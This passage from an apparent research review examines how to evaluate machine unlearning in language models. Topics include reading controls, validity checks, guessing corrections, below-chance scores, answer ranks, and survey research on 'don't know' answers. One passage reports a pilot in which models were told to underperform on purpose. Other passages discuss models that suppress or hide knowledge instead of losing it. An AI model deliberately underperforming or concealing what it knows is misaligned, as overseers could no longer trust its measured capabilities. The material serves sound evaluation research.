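where s is the proportional drop in replies that endorse the narrative, and g is the share of replies that are empty, repetitive, off-topic or otherwise degraded. Suppose the original model endorses the narrative in 10 of 15 replies. An early copy endorses it in 4 and produces one broken reply, so s is 0.6, g is 0.07 and the score is 0.52. A later copy never endorses it but breaks down in 9 of the 15, which gives an s of 1, a g of 0.6 and a score of only 0.16. Counting endorsements alone would have favoured the later copy. Makovska and Fletcher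 found that late copies often "succeeded" in just this way and that the useful ones came from the middle of training.

The single score still doesn't show which problem a model has. A model that works normally but has dropped only a quarter of its endorsements scores 0.25, and so does one that has dropped them all but breaks down in half its replies. Evaluations should therefore report the two components alongside the score.

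### Giving the model the answer

A more direct check is to put the fact in the prompt. The tester writes that Maren Oskvold was born in Visby and then asks where she was born. The model can answer from the prompt alone, so a reference model that was never trained on text about Oskvold should pass. A model that can't repeat the answer is broken on this topic, whether or not it still stores the fact, so its wrong answers to ordinary questions are not evidence that the fact is gone.

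Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published a version of this control in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, though their aim was to keep unlearned models useful to someone who supplies a document containing the removed information. They made two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, forget 5% of the TOFU authors, and asked each question both on its own and with the true answer placed above it. A judging model marked each reply right or wrong and agreed with a human on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

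| Model and method | Correct without the answer | Correct with the answer in the prompt | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

RMU's perfect forgetting score on Gemma can't be interpreted, because the model fails just as badly with the answer in front of it. Without the middle column, RMU would look like the best method for Gemma, since it also preserved the most general usefulness. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered predictions instead of just penalising the true answer, did best on the reading control but left more of the facts in place.

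Models fail this control in different ways, so the replies are worth reading. One prompt stated that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. The RMU model answered "sb sb sb", while the NPO model wrote fluently that she grew up in Tokyo. Peng and colleagues suggest that RMU distorts the activations of the forgotten words, so the model can't process them when they reappear in a prompt. NPO's penalty on the true answer seems to carry over to prompts that supply it. A fluent "Tokyo" may therefore mean that the model has learned to avoid "Karachi", which is closer to suppression than to a general breakdown. A refusal would be a third case, since a model may process the passage correctly and still decline to answer.

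Passing the control doesn't show that the fact is gone, because a model that remembers Oskvold's birthplace will pass too. A damaged model can also pass. Peng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for behaving like the original whenever the answer is in the prompt. This raised RMU's scores on the reading control to 0.99 and 0.97, while its scores without the answer stayed at 0.01. The repaired Gemma model could use information about the topic in the prompt, but it still couldn't write about the topic unaided. In one example without the answer, it produced "Author Kuwait author author Middle".

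*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) uses a related control. It tests whether AI agents with a stored memory of past conversations comply when a user asks them to forget something. When a question requires the agent to work out the fact from other details, silence counts as forgetting only if the agent can work it out in a control version of the conversation. This rules out agents that could never have done so.

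### Checking the test before the model

All these controls concern the unlearned model, but an experiment can go wrong before unlearning begins. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, require an experiment to pass three checks before anyone interprets its scores. They worked with models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 100 questions to forget and 900 to retain, and trained a reference model for each original model.

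The first check is whether the original model knew the answers. The original model must beat the reference model by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set and stay within 3 points of it on the retain set, and no question may appear in both sets. MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of fictitious people, failed under the training recipe used because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions, against 6.2% for the reference. That gap of 12.7 points is too small for a method to demonstrate much forgetting. MMBench, a general test of picture understanding, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions. A random split would therefore put copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, and the model would keep training on questions it was meant to forget.

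The scoring rule must also tell right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues tried a lenient rule that accepts any reply containing the correct letter. When they left the options out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a wrong one, so the rule barely distinguished between them. Even with the options shown, an NPO model scored 0.90 by this rule and 0.67 by a stricter one, because unlearning had damaged its ability to pick a single answer and it listed several letters. Strict scoring can also mislead, because some damaged models always pick the last option.

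The final check is whether the training code does what the researchers intended. With correct code, a test model gained 31 points on the forget questions beyond any general improvement. The gain fell to 2 points when the researchers deliberately trained the model for too short a time, and it disappeared when they trained the model to predict the question as well as the answer. Neither run produced an error message, so a researcher could have gone on to "unlearn" facts that the model had never learned.

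Five combinations of model and benchmark passed. Khan and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to them at three learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model, and repeated most runs with different random seeds, producing 234 unlearned models. They called a model healthy if it still answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly, and collapsed otherwise. By this definition, 170 models were healthy and 64 had collapsed.

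The reference models answered between 77% and 82% of the forget questions correctly, because general knowledge and the retained material were often enough. The right target was therefore around 80%, and a model that scored far below it had overshot. Khan and colleagues measured the distance from the target as

D = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

where both differences are from the reference model. At the lowest learning rate, ranking the six methods by forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by D. At the highest rate, where most methods caused collapse, the order reversed. On MMBench the reversal was complete for LLaVA, the main model in the study. A method that trains on random wrong answers had the lowest forget accuracy, which would usually make it the winner, and was the farthest from the reference. Some of this is arithmetic, since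 once forget accuracy is below the target, every further drop adds to D. But it is also the practical danger, because a researcher who reports only forget accuracy will pick the most damaged model.

Khan and colleagues also checked whether each healthy model had ended up closer to the reference than the original model was. If it had ended up farther away, no unlearning at all would have been better. Measured by accuracy, 132 of the 170 healthy models had moved closer. But measured by average activations near the final layer on the forget questions, 159 had moved farther away. This shows that a model can reach the right accuracy without coming to resemble a model that never saw the data. It doesn't prove that the facts survived, because a large edit in an irrelevant direction would also increase the distance.

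Reordering the answer options gave better evidence of surviving knowledge. In the main experiment, LLaVA had partly memorised the exact form of the questions, and it lost much of its advantage over the reference when the options were reordered. The team therefore trained new original and reference models on several orders of each question, so that they would learn the content, and produced 36 more unlearned models. They then looked at the forget questions that each model got wrong in the original order. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. Unlearning had apparently suppressed some answers only in the format used for training. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, which is no real difference. Both results come from one type of model and a single random seed.

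### Where to draw the line

Khan and colleagues describe the 70% threshold as a design choice, and their main findings held when they varied it from 60% to 80%. Across that range, between 75% and 84% of healthy models were closer to the reference on accuracy, and 93% or 94% were farther away in activations. Lower forget accuracy also went with a smaller D among healthy models at every threshold, though the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.77.

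The label "healthy" is harder to defend for an individual model. Some reference models answered every retained question correctly, so an unlearned model could lose 30 points and still qualify, but it could lose only 20 where the reference scored 90%. A threshold relative to the reference would treat the settings alike, and Khan and colleagues also report results for models within 10 points of it. But that filter holds one half of D nearly constant, so the correlation between forget accuracy and D rises to 0.89 almost by construction. Dorna and colleagues use a relative limit, a 20% loss in usefulness, but choosing it is just as much a matter of judgment.

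Any threshold on overall retain accuracy also misses damage confined to one topic. Khan and colleagues drew their retained questions at random from the same benchmark as the forget questions, without favouring those closest to the forget questions. The RMU model that scored zero on the space shuttle would still pass a 70% threshold on general knowledge, where it scored 84%. To interpret a wrong answer about Oskvold, a tester needs to know how the model handles questions about her colleagues in the retain set, and whether it can repeat "Visby" when the prompt supplies it.

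## Forced choice: scores above, at and below chance

When a model answers "I don't know", a tester can learn more by requiring it to choose from a list. For the question about Maren Oskvold's birthplace, the options might be A. Turku, B. Visby, C. Graz and D. Cork. A model that has lost the fact can only guess, so over many such questions it should get about 25% right. The score will be higher if the model has only learned to decline, because it will still tend to pick the right answers.

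A model trained to decline may do so even when told to answer with a single letter. Test software usually avoids this by ignoring the written reply and reading the probability the model gives to each of the four letters as its next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the standard tools score multiple-choice exams this way by default. A forced choice leaves out "don't know" because that option would let the model decline again.

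### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of a model's right answers are luck. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and picks blindly among the c options on the rest. Its expected share of right answers, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k) / c

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c)

A model that gets 40% right with four options has k = 0.15 / 0.75, so it knows 20% of the answers. Counting wrong answers gives the same result. Blind guessing among four options produces three wrong answers for every right one, so if the model got 60 of 100 questions wrong, it also guessed about 20 correctly. That leaves about 20 of its 40 right answers that it knew. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula in this second way.

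The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. But a model can rule out Graz and Cork from Oskvold's surname alone. A model that could narrow every question down to two options like this would score 50%, and the formula would estimate that it knows a third of the facts when it knows none of them.

Guessing also makes multiple-choice scores less sensitive to forgetting. In *POPS* (2026), gradient ascent on MLLMU-Bench lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5% to 40.2%, a relative drop of under 8%. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 25.7% to 14.5%, a relative drop of 44%. After the correction for guessing, the multiple-choice figures become 24.7% and 20.3%, a relative drop of 18%. Lucky guesses therefore explain some of the difference between the two formats. The rest may arise because a model can recognise an answer it no longer produces unaided.

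An average can also hide changes on individual questions, since a fact lost and a fact gained cancel out. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare each question before and after training. They take F, the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after, and subtract what luck alone would produce:

chance-adjusted forgetting = F − (1 − p before) / (c − 1) × (1 − p after)

The fraction is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the last factor is the share of wrong answers afterwards. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and F is 10%, the luck term is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%. Subtracting that from F leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Harmon and colleagues designed the measure for ordinary further training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. They warn that a positive value may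 mean only that the model has stopped producing knowledge it still has.

The measure gives odd results when applied to unlearning. A model that scored 80% beforehand knew about 73% of the answers. If unlearning removes all of that knowledge and the model guesses blindly, it will still get a quarter of the questions it used to answer correctly right by luck. F is then 60% and chance-adjusted forgetting is 55%. If the model instead picks a wrong answer every time, chance-adjusted forgetting reaches the full 73%. This value is higher even though the model could hardly avoid the right answer so reliably without some information about which one it is.

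### How many questions it takes

Blind guessing among four options averages 25%, but the score on a single test can be well above or below that. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is the number of questions. About 95% of blind guessers score within two standard deviations of the average. The last column of the table below gives the share of facts that a model could know and still score within that range about half the time.

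| Questions | Range for blind guessing | Knowledge the test misses half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12% to 38% | 18% |
| 120 | 17% to 33% | 10% |
| 400 | 21% to 29% | 6% |

If a tester turned TOFU's 40-question task into a four-option exam, a model that had kept seven of the 40 facts would pass as ignorant about half the time. This seriously limits tests of privacy requests, where the forget set may be a few dozen facts about one person and the tester has no more facts to ask about. Rewording the questions helps only if the model makes a new guess each time. Adding options helps either way. With ten options instead of four, the 18% in the top row falls to about 10%.

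### Ignorant models that beat chance

A model that doesn't know the answer can still score above chance, because the options themselves can give it away. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions from WMDP's biology section and showed three language models only the answer options. The models picked the right one 55%, 51% and 50% of the time, and always choosing the longest option scored 46%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 items, whereas independent blind guessing would have produced about 20. The team dropped those 405 and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

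| Training data | All items | The 405 guessable items | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Correcting for guessing implies that even the strictly filtered model knows 20% of the answers on the full test and 13% on the sturdier one. Some of that 13% probably still comes from clues, since an item stayed in the test if at least one of the three models missed it. Some may be real knowledge, picked up from ordinary biology or from documents that the filter missed. We can't tell from the score how much comes from each. The right target for an unlearned model is therefore a reference model's score, not 25%, as with Khan and colleagues' picture questions.

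A model can also score low because it has had little practice with the multiple-choice format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with blocklisted biology terms. Both models gained only about two points on the sturdier test, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

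Models also favour certain positions in the list, and these differ from model to model. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, chose the last of four options 22 times in 50. In *SCOPE* (2025), several older models from OpenAI and Meta leaned towards the first option, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the last. An ignorant model will score above chance if the right answers cluster in the position it favours, and below chance if they rarely appear there.

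*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives a simple check, which is to add up a model's accuracies at the four answer positions. A model that ignores the content of the options and picks A, B, C and D in the proportions seen in *PageRecall* (16%, 16%, 24% and 44%) will be right 16% of the time when the answer is at A and 44% of the time when it is at D. Its four accuracies must add up to 100%, so it scores exactly 25% if the right answers are spread evenly. A total well above 100% means that the content of the options is affecting the choice. On the legal exam questions in that paper, position bias and guessable options were separate problems. The model with almost no position bias was the best at guessing the answer from the options alone.

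The usual remedy for position bias is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. But averaging the four results can hide knowledge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models that picked the first letter shown about 95% of the time, regardless of the options' content. Such a model averages close to 25% even on facts it retains. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) derives this limit for position bias in general.

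The knowledge is still visible in the scores behind the choices. Suppose that being listed first adds 3 points to an option's score and a stored fact adds 1 point to Visby's. The model then picks the first option in all four orders and is right once. If the tester adds up each option's scores over the four orders, every option gets the 3-point bonus once, and Visby leads by 4 points. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses this method, with the logarithms of the letters' probabilities as the scores.

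A stricter rule, from *CMMU* (2024), counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. A model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of passing a four-option question, and a model that always picks the same position never passes. The rule is useful for proving that a model still knows a fact, but poor for proving that the fact is gone, because a single wrong answer counts as ignorance.

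Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, asked a model ten four-option questions about claims in research papers, putting each question's options in all 24 possible orders. Before unlearning, the model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly, so its knowledge did not depend on the answer's position. After unlearning, it answered 114 correctly, or 47.5%, which corresponds to 30% known after correcting for guessing.

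This would be strong evidence of surviving knowledge if the 240 versions were independent, but they come from only ten questions. A model with no knowledge of the answers that guessed consistently would give the same answer to a question in all 24 orders. It would get five or more of the ten questions right about 8% of the time. The 47.5% average might mean that the model kept about half the claims in full, or that it retained all ten so weakly that the order of the options decides the answer. Results for each question would distinguish these possibilities.

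### At chance with something left

A score at chance can also be the direct result of training. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) taught a tiny network which of three symbols tends to follow another. They then trained it to give all three the same probability after two of the symbols. Accuracy on those two fell from 91% to about 33%, the level of blind guessing. When they restored the original pattern for one of the two, accuracy on the other rose to more than 75% without any direct training on it. Both symbols had originally followed the same rule, so the network may have partly generalised from one to the other. Still, a developer can train a model to spread its choices evenly over the options, so a score at chance doesn't prove that the underlying knowledge has gone.

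### Below chance

If a model answers 10% of four-option questions correctly, the correction for guessing gives k = −20%. The share of answers a model knows can't be negative, so the assumption that it guesses blindly on the rest must be wrong.

Clinical psychologists use this reasoning in symptom validity tests, which detect feigned memory loss. In a typical test, a patient looks at a series of pictures, then sees pairs of pictures and has to pick the one in each pair that was in the series. Someone with no memory of the pictures will get about half right. Someone who gets only 30 of 100 pairs right almost certainly remembers the pictures and is avoiding the right answers, because blind guessing scores that low only about four times in 100,000.

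A score below chance is a reliable sign of hidden knowledge, but it is rare even in people who are faking. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same in small language models. In a preregistered pilot with 24,000 trials, three models answered ten-option exam questions in four subjects, and one set of instructions told them to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below the chance level of 10%. Two of the models could avoid the right answer, since they scored as low as 2% to 3% in some subjects when told to pick the least likely option, but they mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third followed it by concentrating its answers on options E and F. Its accuracy on physics questions rose by 33 points where E was correct and fell by 23 points where A was. On a test with few right answers at E or F, that habit alone could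 push a score below chance without any knowledge of the answers. These models had not been through unlearning, so the pilot is relevant here only to how scores should be interpreted. A score at or above chance doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, and a score below chance counts as evidence of it only after the tester has reordered the options.

Unlearning itself can push scores below chance. Many methods keep lowering the right answer's probability even after it is level with the wrong ones, because nothing in the training makes them stop. This can produce an inverted preference, a learned tendency to rank the right answer last. A model that did this every time would score 0%, and anyone who noticed could recover every answer by choosing the least probable option. Yet Gu and colleagues interpret lower accuracy on WMDP as stronger unlearning, with no lower limit, which makes 0% the best possible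 result. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) avoids this by correcting for guessing and keeping its score between 0 and 1, so that 5% and 25% accuracy count as equally good. This removes the reward for pushing accuracy below chance, but it also hides below-chance results that would warn of an inverted preference.

Accuracy can fail to show the overshoot at all. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, made them forget 48 of those people, and tested them with a forced choice among 12 cities. In some models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts were certain to still be stored there. These models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of reference models that had never learned about these people.

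The true city was far less probable in every unlearned model than in the reference, which distinguished them from a model that had never learned about the person. The gap was smallest for RMU, where the true city was typically about 2,500 times less probable. Ignorance of a person would not explain such a low probability for their birthplace. Some of the drop came from general damage, because the unlearned models usually also gave lower probabilities to the cities of people whom no model had learned about. But the probabilities of the forgotten people's cities fell further in every case. Kaleem cites a similar finding in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), where the gap was smaller, a factor of about 17.

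This check needs a reference model and access to the probabilities. It gives good evidence that someone has tampered with a fact, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the fact. If unlearning makes all 12 cities less probable for a forgotten person, the true one may not stand out. To find out whether it does, a tester has to see where the right answer ranks among the options.

### Where the right answer ranks

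Chen and colleagues use ranks for this purpose. They require that an unlearned model not consistently rank the right answer first or last, since consistently ranking it last would still reveal it. Their detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text as input, after unlearning that targeted 25 of the 500 fictitious people in MLLMU-Bench.

Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), combines three kinds of training:

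- **Lowering the answer.** An NPO-style penalty makes the answer itself less probable, for example a person's name, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
- **Learning to abstain.** A frozen copy of the original model receives an instruction saying that it has no information about the person. The model in training learns to imitate the copy's replies, with the words of the true answer blocked.
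- **Keeping the rest.** For people in the retain set, the frozen copy receives the right answer in its prompt, and the model in training imitates that.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues made the original model decline without changing its parameters. In one version, the prompt told it to reply "I don't know". In the other, called steering, they added a fixed vector to the model's activations. They computed the vector from 32 questions, as the average difference between the activations when the model was told to answer and when it was told to decline. All four models faced the same 120 questions about the forgotten people:

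| Model | Correct, free to decline | Replied exactly "I don't know" | Correct, forced choice | Average answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67% | 0% | 64.17% | +1.30 |
| Told to decline | 0% | 100% | 43.33% | −0.24 |
| Steered to decline | 0% | 92.50% | 45.83% | +0.16 |
| FASD | 5.00% | 70.00% | 15.83% | −3.69 |

When the two models that had declined to answer could no longer abstain, they answered 43% and 46% of the questions correctly, well above the 17% to 33% expected from blind guessing. By the usual measure, both had forgotten everything.

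But the forced choice recovered only part of the knowledge missing from the declining models' written replies. These models had the same parameters as the original, so they still stored all the same facts. After correction for guessing, the original's score indicated knowledge of 52% of the answers, while the declining models' scores indicated 24% and 28%. The instruction and the steering evidently interfered with the choice of letter as well as the written reply. If an instruction alone can hide about half of a model's knowledge from a forced choice, a score close to the 25% expected from guessing is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

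The answer margin is the logarithm of the right letter's probability minus that of the most probable wrong letter. A margin of +1.30 means that the right letter is typically 3.7 times as probable as the most probable wrong letter, and a margin of −3.69 means that the wrong letter is about 40 times as probable as the right one. A lower margin, which Chen and colleagues treat as evidence of forgetting, is hard to interpret on its own because an ignorant model will also have a negative average margin. At least one of the three wrong letters will usually be more probable than the right one. How negative the average should be depends on how confidently an ignorant model guesses, and the study has no reference model to show that.

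The ranks are easier to interpret. An ignorant model should put the right answer in each of the four places about equally often:

| Rank of the right answer | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| FASD | 19 (15.83%) | 36 (30.00%) | 36 (30.00%) | 29 (24.17%) |
| Expected from ignorance | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The right answer came last no more often than chance would predict, so FASD didn't produce a full inversion. A statistical test across all four ranks gives p = 0.09, so chance could plausibly have produced the uneven spread of ranks. On retained questions, the model still put the right answer first 63% of the time.

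The first column alone is more suspicious. Blind guessing would produce 19 or fewer right answers out of 120 only about 1% of the time. Any tester would have checked this column anyway, because it gives the accuracy, so it wasn't picked afterwards for being the oddest.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could gain from this. One strategy is to discard the model's first choice and guess among the other three options. The right answer is among those three in 101 of 120 cases, and a random pick then finds it a third of the time, so the strategy's success rate is 101 / 360 = 28.06%. (The paper gives 28.07%, apparently from rounding.) They conclude that the attacker has no statistically detectable advantage over 25%. That seems too generous, because the strategy beats 25% whenever the model's first choice is right less than a quarter of the time, and the evidence that it is right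 less often than that is fairly good. But the advantage is small. Allowing for the sample size, the strategy's true success rate is between about 25.5% and 30%.

The effect also depended on the order of the options. When the team rotated the options in each question so that the right answer appeared once in each position, FASD's average accuracy was 27.71%, compared with 56.04% for the original model. After a further adjustment for favoured positions, the figures were 30.00% and 57.50%. FASD's accuracy was no longer below chance, so at least part of the earlier below-chance score probably came from a bias toward certain positions rather than avoidance of the right answer.

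A sample of 120 questions is too small to show whether a little knowledge remains. A score of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 38%, so the model could know anywhere from none to 18% of the facts. By the same measure, the original model knew 43%. The result rules out that most of this knowledge survived in a form the test can detect, but a substantial minority of it may have. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 120 questions concern only 25 people, and a model that recognises one face may get several questions right.

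### What removing each part did

Chen and colleagues also retrained the model several times, leaving out one part of FASD each time:

| Version | Correct, free to decline | Correct, forced choice | Correct on retained questions | Declined retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FASD | 5.00% | 15.83% | 62.33% | 1.16% |
| Without lowering the answer | 42.50% | 50.00% | 49.18% | 0.53% |
| Without learning to abstain | 53.33% | 58.33% | 60.17% | 0.00% |
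| Without blocking answer words | 16.67% | 21.67% | 57.04% | 0.42% |
| Without keeping the rest | 3.33% | 8.33% | 2.24% | 100.00% |

They attribute the loss of knowledge to the part that lowers the answer's probability, and the second row supports this, since the forced-choice score is 50% without that part. The third row fits less well, because that version still lowers the answer's probability yet scored 58.33%, not far below the original model's 64.17%. The part meant to remove the knowledge therefore removed little by itself, possibly because it makes the written answer less probable, while the forced choice compares letters. The low score of the full method depends on training the model to abstain. The forced choice was meant to be independent of abstention, but results from the declining models had already shown that it isn't entirely independent.

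The last row shows why lower is not always better. Without training on retained questions, the model declined all of them and scored 8.33% on the forced choice, the lowest figure in the table. Blind guessing would score that low in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Chen and colleagues nevertheless mark lower forced-choice scores as better in their table, which contradicts their requirement that the right answer should not be pushed to the bottom. The version without word blocking came closest to 25%, at 21.67%.

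One of their summary measures has a similar weakness. "Honest refusal" is the share of questions on which a model replies "I don't know" and also gets the forced choice wrong. FASD scored 58.33%. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 56.67% when instructed to decline. The instruction made it reply "I don't know", and it also chose the wrong letter on more than half of the questions.

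FASD also lowered ordinary accuracy on the forgotten people in the two other models tested, from 49% to 2% in a smaller Qwen model and from 52% to 19% in LLaVA. The effect weakened as the forget set grew. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy dropped by 57 points when the forget set contained 5% of the people, and by 38 points when it contained 15%.

Qwen3-VL-8B got its lowest score, 2 of 120 questions right, when Chen and colleagues began its reply with words that lead into an answer, to keep it from declining. They take this as a sign that no knowledge was left to extract. But a model that knew nothing and named a letter every time would get about 30 right. Either the model was still abstaining, and most of its replies named no letter, or it was avoiding the correct letter.

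Khan and colleagues found that MLLMU-Bench failed their check of prior knowledge under a different training recipe, which is another reason to want a reference model here. The original model's score of 62% suggests that Chen and colleagues' training taught it many of the facts, but only a model trained without the 25 people's profiles could show how many of its correct answers depended on them.

That gap matters most for one result in their main table. The rank and margin tests used the benchmark's original pictures. On a separate set with altered pictures and reworded questions about the same forgotten people, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 40% correctly after FASD, down from 61%. After correcting for guessing, that corresponds to 20% known, or more if the model declined some questions, which it was allowed to do. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain this, because the model got only 4% right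 when the team reworded the original questions and kept the pictures. The suppression may be tied to particular images of a face, so that it works less well when the picture is changed. A reference model's score on the same set would show how much of the 40% is surviving knowledge and how much comes from options that are easy to guess.

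## What survey research found about "don't know" answers

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether "don't know" answers hide what people know. When they question large samples of the public about politics, they have to decide whether to offer "don't know" as an option and how to count the people who choose it.

Survey respondents may say "don't know" because they have no answer, or because they could answer but don't want to make the effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick developed the second explanation in 1991 under the name satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of doing the work needed for the best one. To answer a question properly, respondents have to work out what it means, recall what they know or feel about it, form a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options. Respondents who satisfice rush these steps or skip some of them, and "don't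 know" is an acceptable reply to almost any question. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the question is hard and when the respondent is less able or less motivated.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers have removed the "don't know" option, or asked people who chose it to answer anyway, and examined the resulting answers. Counting the "don't knows" isn't enough, because both explanations predict more of them on hard questions and from poorly informed people.

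### Opinions

The best-known evidence for satisficing comes from Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys, comparing attitude questions with and without a no-opinion option. Attitude questions have no right answer, so the researchers could not judge the quality of the replies by whether they were correct and had to use other measures.

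One measure was consistency over time. Suppose 20% of respondents have no view on a policy and pick one of two sides at random when they have to answer, while the other 80% repeat their earlier answer nine times out of ten. If researchers ask everyone twice, 82% of the answers will match. A no-opinion option should remove the random answers and raise the figure to 90%. The other measure was whether answers changed when researchers deliberately changed the question, as real opinions should.

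Omitting the option did not reduce quality on either measure. The people who would otherwise have declined seem to have given answers about as good as everyone else's. People with the least education and those who put little effort into the survey chose the option most often. It was also chosen more on questions that came late in the survey. The effect of lateness is good evidence of satisficing, since people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions. The effect of education is weaker evidence, because less educated people may have fewer opinions about policy. People also chose the option more often when they answered in secret than aloud. They may have made less effort when nobody was listening, but secrecy also makes it less embarrassing to admit having no opinion.

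Krosnick and colleagues concluded that surveys with a no-opinion option may lose some meaningful opinions without improving the remaining answers. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) report in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that many survey organisations now leave the option out of policy questions.

Leaving out a "don't know" option doesn't necessarily stop people from declining to give an opinion. Many attitude questions have a middle option such as "neither agree nor disagree". In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith found that the vast majority of people who chose it had no opinion and were using it to save face. Counting these answers as "don't know" changed the surveys' results significantly.

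### Facts

A forced opinion is useful if the respondent really holds it, but a forced answer to a factual question can also be a lucky guess, which makes the respondent look better informed than they are.

The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that researchers should take that risk. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (1999) and other articles, he criticised the usual practice of adding up correct answers, because the total depends on willingness to guess as well as on knowledge. If two people can each rule out two of the four options on every question, one who guesses will get about half of them right, while one who says "don't know" will score zero. Mondak believed that such partial knowledge was common among people who said "don't know", and that the tendency to guess varied with personality. If so, the usual scores would understate what the public knows and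 distort comparisons between groups. He recommended multiple-choice questions that don't explicitly offer "don't know", as is normal in educational tests.

Knowledge scores do rise without the option. Miller and Orr compared three versions of a web survey, which encouraged "don't know", discouraged it or left it out, and estimated knowledge was highest when they left it out. But this would happen even if the option hid no knowledge at all. Suppose 100 people answer a question with three options, and 40 of them know the answer:

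| | Know | Guess blindly | Say "don't know" | Right answers | Right after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option offered | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Option left out | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The score rises by ten points because 30 more people guess and a third of them are right by chance. To find hidden knowledge, researchers have to look for a gain of more than ten points.

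In two national survey experiments, Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested whether discouraging "don't know" improved people's answers to multiple-choice and open questions. The blog What People Know described the experiments in *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011). Blind guesses at open questions are seldom right, so a higher score on them is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a higher score on multiple-choice questions. Luskin and Bullock found only a slight gain on the open questions, and they called the gain on the multiple-choice questions spurious. They advised researchers not to discourage "don't know" and thought the only remaining question was whether to encourage it.

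*A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports that respondents whom Luskin and Bullock discouraged from saying "don't know" got 60.7% of the multiple-choice answers right. Correcting for guessing reduces this to 47.1%, so more than a fifth of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested Mondak's claim more directly. They let people answer "don't know" and then asked those who did for their best guess. If these people had partial knowledge, their guesses should have beaten chance. Statistically, they did not, and the researchers advised caution about Mondak's recommendations.

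Some people who say "don't know" may know the answer even when the group's best guesses look no better than chance. In their *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood use this experiment, Luskin and Bullock's and two other studies to estimate that about 3% of people who know a fact still choose "don't know". Suppose 60 of every 100 people know a fact and 20 say they don't. About two of those 20 would actually know it. On a question with two options, such a group would guess right about 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher would need best guesses from roughly 500 people who had said "don't know" to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Missing it would matter little for an estimate of public knowledge, because only about two people in 100 would be miscounted.

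Mondak's argument also implies that people who say "don't know" should know less than those who answer correctly but more than those who answer wrongly. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this with a statistical model that estimates each person's general level of political knowledge and how that level relates to right answers, wrong answers and "don't knows". He found that "don't know" indicated less knowledge than a wrong answer did. This was true of both high and low scorers on each of the five main personality traits, which contradicts the claim that the meaning of "don't know" depends strongly on personality.

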